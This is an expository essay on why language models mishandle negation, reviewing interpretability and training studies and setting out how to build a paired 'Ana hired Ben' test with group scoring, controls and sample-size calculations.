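Avoiding a word may be hard partly because the model has to represent it to avoid it. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that an instruction not to mention something could make the forbidden word more accessible, especially if a long or related text followed. Early layers suppressed the word, but a few attention heads in the middle layers amplified it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept could still be recovered from the model's vectors, though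 less clearly than one the prompt had simply mentioned. Both studies used instructions rather than questions, so they are only indirect evidence about why models repeat an answer that the question has negated.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___ | What is not the capital of Spain? |
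| Models studied most closely | Llama 3.1 and Mistral, after pretraining only | Gemma 3, tuned to follow instructions |
| How "not" changes the answer | Mostly by building a concept for the negated phrase | By weakening the original answer and promoting a favourite |
| Why it fails | Late attention brings back a familiar association | The change is too weak, or the favourite is the original answer |

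The prompts could account for much of the difference. "Not gas" leaves solids and liquids, and "not in Asia" leaves a few continents, so a model can construct a definite concept from the remaining options. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities with nothing else in common, so a model can do little more than pick one. On this view, models construct a concept when the negated phrase has a natural opposite, and otherwise fall back on a default answer.

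The evidence for construction could also partly reflect a model's favourite answers. If Llama promotes "America" for "not in Asia", it may have computed which places lie outside Asia, or it may promote "America" whichever continent the prompt excludes. Comparing "not in Asia" with "not in America" would distinguish these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The two explanations of failure can describe the same late head. A head that attends to "Spain" and retrieves "Madrid" is a shortcut under one explanation and, under the other, a retrieval head that "not" did not suppress. But the interventions had different effects. Disabling all the late attention corrected many of the animal prompts, while blocking what the selected heads took from words like "Spain" only reduced Gemma's repetition from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the effect of the neurons reduced it to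 58.6%.

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies, though one uses the base version and the other the instruction-tuned version. It would be the obvious model for testing both kinds of prompt with the same method. Until somebody does this, differences between models remain another possible explanation.

### Strengthening the effect by training

If the effect of "not" points the right way but is too weak, training could amplify it. Yoon and colleagues built a training target for Gemma 3 from its own logits:

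target = original + β × (negated − original)

"Original" and "negated" are the model's logits for the two versions of a question. With β = 1, the target is the model's existing output. The method raised β until another answer scored higher than the original one, by a margin that grew with the model's initial confidence. It was trained on one of six collections of factual questions and tested on the other five.

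| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| Amplified logits | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning on another answer of the same type | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Penalty for the original answer | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Preference for the other answer over the original | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

*Per cent, as Yoon and colleagues measured it on the five collections not used in training. Variety is the share of answers other than the most frequent one for each type of question.*

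The simpler methods also stop the model from repeating the original answer, but more crudely. When the original answer was penalised, over 40% of the model's changed answers named the wrong kind of thing. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model favoured a few answers. On new questions from the collection it had trained on, it gave the same answer about 92% of the time within each question type. When the favoured answer was also the original one, its change rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

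Amplifying the logits avoided both problems and barely changed Gemma's scores on general tests. This is evidence that Gemma already registered the negation, because the method only exaggerates a change that is already there. However, Yoon and colleagues report that after this training the change rate was 67.1% where the original answer was not the favourite and 40.2% where it was. Those two groups can't average 85%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or describe a different set of questions.

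### Finding the "not" and finding its scope

On both accounts, models register that a negation is present, but knowing what it applies to is a separate ability. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion). Each model saw ten solved examples and then a new sentence from a collection of reviews. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation cue is "not" and the annotated scope, the part it applies to, is "call customer service often".

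| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cue | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 (always "not") |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 (the cue and everything after it) |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 (the same) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 (last word of the sentence) |
| Mark every token with 0 or 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 (the cue and everything after it) |

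*Accuracy in per cent, as Yanaka and Yamamoto measured it.*

Most of these scores are no better than those of the simple rules. On cues, both models did slightly worse than a program that always outputs "not", and GPT-J's best score for scope was only 1.2 points above its rule's. Only Qwen3 clearly beat the rule, in two of the four scope formats. A model that understood scope should give the same answer in any format, but part of the variation between formats must come from the formats themselves, since producing one digit per token is awkward for a language model.

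They next asked whether the models form a reusable representation of each task. They recorded the activations of the ten most influential attention heads while a model processed the solved examples, averaged each head's activations over many prompts, and added the averages together to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations for a new sentence, presented without examples, should make the model perform the task. A second method replaces the activations at the end of the prompt instead of adding to them.

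Such vectors worked in about 90% of cases for GPT-J and 80% for Qwen3 when the task was naming the cue, and in between 0% and 50% when it was finding the scope. These rates cover only sentences the model had already solved with ten examples, so they aren't success rates for all sentences. Every sentence also contained "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that simply made the model output "not" would score well on naming the cue. The scope result is also hard to interpret because, as Yanaka and Yamamoto mention, the answer is usually several words long.

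Difficulty with scope is unlikely to explain why models answer "Madrid", because it is fairly clear what "not" applies to in the question about Spain. Scope is more likely to matter in longer sentences and in tests such as CondaQA, where changing the scope of the negation changes the right answer.

### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

People rarely ask questions like "Which city is not the capital of Spain?" A listener would probably look puzzled, or take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". A model trained on human conversation could learn to treat the "not" as a slip too, in which case repeating the negated answer would be an attempt to be helpful. Yoon and colleagues didn't screen out such questions, and they told GPT-5.6 Luna not to reject a question merely because it would be unusual in ordinary conversation.

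Models do make this error on yes/no questions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether somebody who must be at the party will probably be there. They negated the same question in two ways, with "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" Accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, far below chance, and answered "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" questions.

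People often use "Is it not correct that…?" to ask for agreement, so "yes" can be a reasonable reply. Kim and colleagues avoided "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" for the same reason and wrote "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?" But "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't have this ambiguity, and "Madrid" is wrong unless the listener ignores "not".

The animal prompts are a better check because some of them are ordinary. "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:" could appear in a school book, and it doesn't look like a mistyped question. Zhou and colleagues don't give separate scores for the four formats, but a model that failed only on the odd ones could hardly average about 50%. Large models also score well below humans on CondaQA, whose questions people wrote about real passages. The oddness of the questions may therefore inflate the repetition rates in Yoon and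 colleagues' test, but it doesn't explain all of the models' errors with negation.

A direct test would state in the prompt that the negation is deliberate. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Dias Barreto and Jana, 2025) tested prompts that include a warning. These improved overall accuracy by at most about 3 points over strong alternatives, but by up to 25 points on wrong options that contain a negation. Yoon and colleagues built a fifth version of their questions, labelled "incorrect option", that relied on an instruction, but they removed it from the final collection and report no results for it. If models that repeat "Madrid" named another city when asked outright for an incorrect answer, that would show that they can do the task but misinterpret the negated question.

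## How can a test be built that memorised word associations cannot pass?

A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain is wrong, but a correct answer may come from careful reading or from a memorised association. Test writers can distinguish these causes by writing questions in sets, so that an answer based on associations is right for one question and wrong for another.

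In 2011, before BERT, Hector Levesque proposed testing computers' common sense with pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". Changing that word changes what "it" refers to, from the trophy to the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that every other clue favours the same answer in both sentences, so a system relying on one of those clues would be right exactly half the time.

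### Eight short passages

The test needs sentences with two people and a reversible verb, meaning one for which either person could be the agent. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia* explains that people need grammar to work out who does what when given a man, a woman and the act of hugging, but not when given a boy, an apple and the act of eating.

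Hugging is still a poor choice because people who are hugged usually hug back, a problem that "hire" avoids. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, re-examined a question set in which 40% of the questions were about kissing, hugging or greeting. When people and some models read that Mary kissed Alice, they tended to assume that somebody had kissed Mary too, which counted as an error.

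Every passage starts with "Ana and Ben work together because one of them hired the other." A second sentence gives the evidence, and the question is always "Who did the hiring?"

| | Second sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana hired Ben. | Ana |
| 2 | Ben hired Ana. | Ben |
| 3 | Ben was hired by Ana. | Ana |
| 4 | Ana was hired by Ben. | Ben |
| 5 | Ana did not hire Ben. | Ben |
| 6 | Ben did not hire Ana. | Ana |
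| 7 | Ben was not hired by Ana. | Ben |
| 8 | Ana was not hired by Ben. | Ana |

Without the opening sentence, readers could not tell who did the hiring in passages 5 to 8. The sentence also makes the negation informative, since a reader who knows that one of them hired the other can infer from "Ana did not hire Ben" that Ben hired Ana. The drawback is that these passages require an extra step of reasoning, so a model that fails only on them may have handled "not" correctly but failed to infer that the other person did the hiring.

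The answer is a name rather than "yes" or "no" because Emura and Sugawara found that models tended to say "yes" to questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?"

### What three shortcuts score

A model that always names the first person in the second sentence would get passages 1, 2, 7 and 8 right and passages 3 to 6 wrong. It would get 7 and 8 right because the passive and the negation cancel out in those passages.

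Another model always answers with the more plausible agent. With two first names, that is the name it associates more strongly with hiring, say Ana. This model gets 1, 3, 6 and 8 right.

A third model ignores "not" but otherwise reads perfectly, so it gets the first four right and the last four wrong.

All three score 50%, the same as guessing. Group consistency gives credit only if every item in a group is right, which separates these three from a model that reads the sentences. Each group of two in the table below pairs passages that differ in only one way: the names are swapped (1 and 2), the active becomes passive with the names in the same order (1 and 4), or "not" is added (1 and 5). The groups of four keep the names in the same order and combine active and passive with and without "not" (1, 4, 5 and 8).

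| Strategy | Single items | Pairs: names swapped | Pairs: active or passive | Pairs: with or without "not" | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the first person | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name the more plausible agent | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignore "not" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

If each item has two options, a guesser gets all k items in a group right with probability (1/2)^k. This is 25% for two items and 6.25% for four, and it would be about 0.4% for all eight passages together.

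The zeros result from the test's design, in which the answer reverses whenever exactly one of three things changes: the order of the names, the voice of the verb or the presence of "not". A model that ignores one of these gives the same answer to both passages in a pair that differs only in that respect, so it gets one right and the other wrong. A model that relies on memorised word associations fails for the same reason. Passages 1 and 2 contain exactly the same words, so a model that responds only to which words occur must give both the same answer.

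The choice of pairs also matters. In the table, the model that ignores "not" passes half of the pairs with swapped names, twice the chance level, so a researcher who used only those pairs might conclude that the model reads well.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted a pair of Levesque's sentences as correct only if the model got both right. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on a large collection of similar sentences, got 89.7% of single sentences right and 79.4% of pairs. On a harder collection, it got 71.5% and 58.5%. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model can still pass a whole group without understanding it if every item contains an accidental clue.

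### Which explanations are left?

Large models of 2026 would probably get all eight passages right. Several controls can narrow down why, and each removes a different explanation.

The design already swaps the names, which rules out the explanation that a model simply prefers "Ana". But the result could still depend on this pair of names, as BERT-large's answers depended on whether the doctor was a man or a woman. The test should therefore include many pairs of names, and each name in a pair should come first in some of the opening sentences.

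Invented words prevent a model from relying on what it has learned about particular names and verbs. In "Ana blicked Ben", only the grammar shows who did the blicking. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) uses two invented nouns in every item and swaps them throughout, so that a model with a preference for one of them scores badly. A low score with invented words is harder to interpret, because earlier work found that unfamiliar strings can themselves cause errors. If the model also fails on "Ana blicked Ben", which has no passive and no "not", the strings are probably the problem.

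The names can also be replaced with people in typical roles, such as a manager and an intern. Knowing who usually hires whom can't explain a correct reading of "The intern hired the manager". Both plausible and implausible events should appear in active and passive form. *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem*, a study of older adults with impaired hearing, did this with sentences in which an eagle attacks a rabbit or a rabbit attacks an eagle. It used 16 sets of four such sentences and added 72 unrelated ones to make the pattern less obvious to participants.

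Replacing "not" with a neutral adverb tests whether a model's answer changes because of the negation or only because a word was added. "Ana did indeed hire Ben" has the same length and structure as "Ana did not hire Ben", but only the first makes Ana the answer to "Who hired Ben?" BERT-large looked sensitive to negation, but no longer did when Kletz and colleagues used "very" as a control.

A small set of sentence structures leaves room for a more elaborate shortcut. A model could name the first person, switch to the other one if the sentence contains "by", and switch again if it contains "not". This rule gets all eight passages right. It also copes with swapped names, invented words, implausible agents and "indeed". Only new structures expose it:

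- "It was Ben that Ana hired." The rule answers Ben, but the answer is Ana.
- "Ana, who did not know Ben, hired him." The rule reacts to a "not" that negates something else and answers Ben, but the answer is again Ana.

If the researcher fine-tunes the model on the test's format, these structures must stay out of the training examples.

Sentences like "It was Ben that Ana hired" are also rare, so a model may fail on them because they are unfamiliar. "It was Ana that hired Ben" is a useful comparison because it has a similar structure but names the agent first. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) describes a listening experiment in which people understood this agent-first type as well as ordinary active sentences, although it is rare. They had more trouble with passives and with the patient-first type. The listeners' difficulty therefore seems to come from expecting the agent first rather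 than from unfamiliar structures in general.

A question-only baseline, in which the model sees the question and the two names but no passage, can rule out the possibility that the questions give away the answers. In this test, the model must score 50% on single items and 0% on groups, because its input is the same for every passage in a group but the correct answers differ. Tests with less balanced groups are easier to pass without the passage. On CondaQA, a model that saw only the questions got 11.8% of groups right, presumably those with the same answer for all four passages. Elazar and colleagues ran similar checks on Levesque's sentences. RoBERTa-large still scored 60.7% when they removed the two nouns that "it" could refer to, and 64.9% when they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun. Both scores should have been about 50%.

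Finally, people should answer the same items, because a model's errors may come from bad questions or from sentences that anybody would find confusing. According to *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?*, participants in one experiment reversed the roles in about a quarter of implausible passives such as "The dog was bitten by the man". Human scores also depend on how the items are presented. Rakshit and colleagues' participants got 85% right when the statements and question appeared together, but 73% when the question came afterwards and they couldn't reread the statements. The original study had reported 90%, partly because it counted two very easy attention checks. GPT-5 and o1-mini beat both of the new human scores, although the models in the original study had looked worse than people.

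### How many questions does the test need?

Ruling out guessing takes few questions. A model that guesses on 20 groups of four questions would pass four or more groups only about 3% of the time. Measuring a small difference between two kinds of question takes many more questions.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that many standard language tests are too small to reliably detect the improvements people report on them. One test with 147 questions could reliably detect only gains of about 5.3 points or more, while papers that claimed progress on it reported an average gain of 1.7.

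Suppose a model answers about 78% of questions correctly, and a researcher wants to detect a gap of 2 points between two independent categories, such as actives and passives about different people. With a false alarm rate of 5% and 80% power, each category needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

questions, where p is the accuracy and δ the gap, both as fractions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

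n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 / 0.02² ≈ 6,700

By the same calculation, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci's two role categories, with 1,242 and 3,175 questions, can reliably detect only gaps of about 3.9 points or more, nearly twice the gap they measured for BERT.

Pairing the questions reduces the number needed. If every active sentence has a passive partner with the same people and the same event, questions that are easy or hard for other reasons affect both categories equally. Pairs in which the model gets both right or both wrong then add nothing to the gap. If d is the share of pairs in which it gets exactly one right, the number of pairs needed is

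n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the model's two answers to each pair were unrelated, it would get exactly one right in about 34% of pairs (d), and the test would still need about 6,700 pairs. If d were only 10%, about 1,950 pairs would be enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a paired analysis of two models was several times more powerful than an unpaired one.

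These pairs should have the same correct answer, as passages 1 and 3 do, so that a model's preference for one name affects both passages equally. Pairs for group scoring need opposite answers, as in passages 1 and 4. The eight passages contain both kinds of pair.

Variants of one item don't count as independent questions, however. Miller notes that in the extreme case, where a model always gets all the variants right or all of them wrong, the whole set counts as only one observation. A thousand questions made from 125 sets of eight could then give no more information than 125 independent questions. Researchers should calculate the standard error from whole sets, and add new people and verbs instead of more versions of Ana and Ben.

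### What would a perfect score leave open?

By the end of 2019, a system had scored over 90% on Levesque's test, but Kocijan and colleagues conclude that its sentences can be solved without the common sense they were meant to measure. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 2011 that people would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

The argument about what success can show goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. In 1988 they argued that people are systematic because they build sentences such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" from the same mental parts by the same operations. They doubted that neural networks without such structured representations could do this reliably. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that most later tests only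 measure behaviour. They distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is handling new combinations correctly, from representational systematicity, which is having internal representations built from reusable parts. They then consider three cases:

1. **The model behaves systematically, but the test has a loophole.** The score says nothing about its representations. Some animals passed a test of "same" and "different" by reacting to how varied the items were, without comparing them.
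2. **The model behaves systematically and the test has no loophole.** On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, it must have systematic representations. Somebody who doesn't share that view would still want to look inside.
3. **The model fails a test without loopholes.** It may lack the representations, or it may have them and not use them. Developmental psychologists have the same problem with a child who fails a task because of distraction.

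It is hard to tell from a perfect score on the hiring test whether a model has a general grasp of who does what or relies on a set of narrower rules. Each control rules out only a shortcut that somebody thought of, and the rule about "by" and "not" shows how easily a shortcut can survive several controls. A model that follows this rule combines information about word order, voice and negation, which is more than memorising associations, but it still lacks that general grasp. The more new structures a model handles, the less likely it is to be relying on narrow rules, though no finite list of sentences can exclude the possibility.

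Pretraining makes it harder to rule out memorisation. Vegner and colleagues use a scale by the philosopher Robert Hadley, in which weak systematicity means understanding new combinations of words that have appeared in the same grammatical positions before, while strong systematicity includes words in positions they never had in training. Nobody can check which positions a word had in a pretrained model's training text, so Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to specially trained models. Yanaka and Yamamoto loosened their definition of systematicity for the same reason when they tested negation. Invented words prevent the model from relying on memorised associations for those words, but it was still trained on countless active and passive sentences.

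A failed test can also be weak evidence about a model's representations. Vegner and colleagues describe a revision of COGS that changed the format of the expected output but not its meaning. The same kinds of model then did much better on new sentence structures, so much of the original failure evidently came from the format.

Denning and colleagues studied activations instead of asking questions partly because a model might answer correctly from memorised templates. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so the two methods have to be combined. The eight passages suit activation patching. Suppose a researcher copies some activations from the run on "Ben was hired by Ana" into the run on "Ana hired Ben". The answer should stay "Ana" if those activations encode the agent, who is Ana in both sentences, and change to "Ben" if they encode only which name comes first. Copying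 from "Ana was hired by Ben" should have the opposite effects. A perfect score on the questions can't distinguish these two possibilities. The passive has two extra words, so the researcher would have to decide which tokens correspond.
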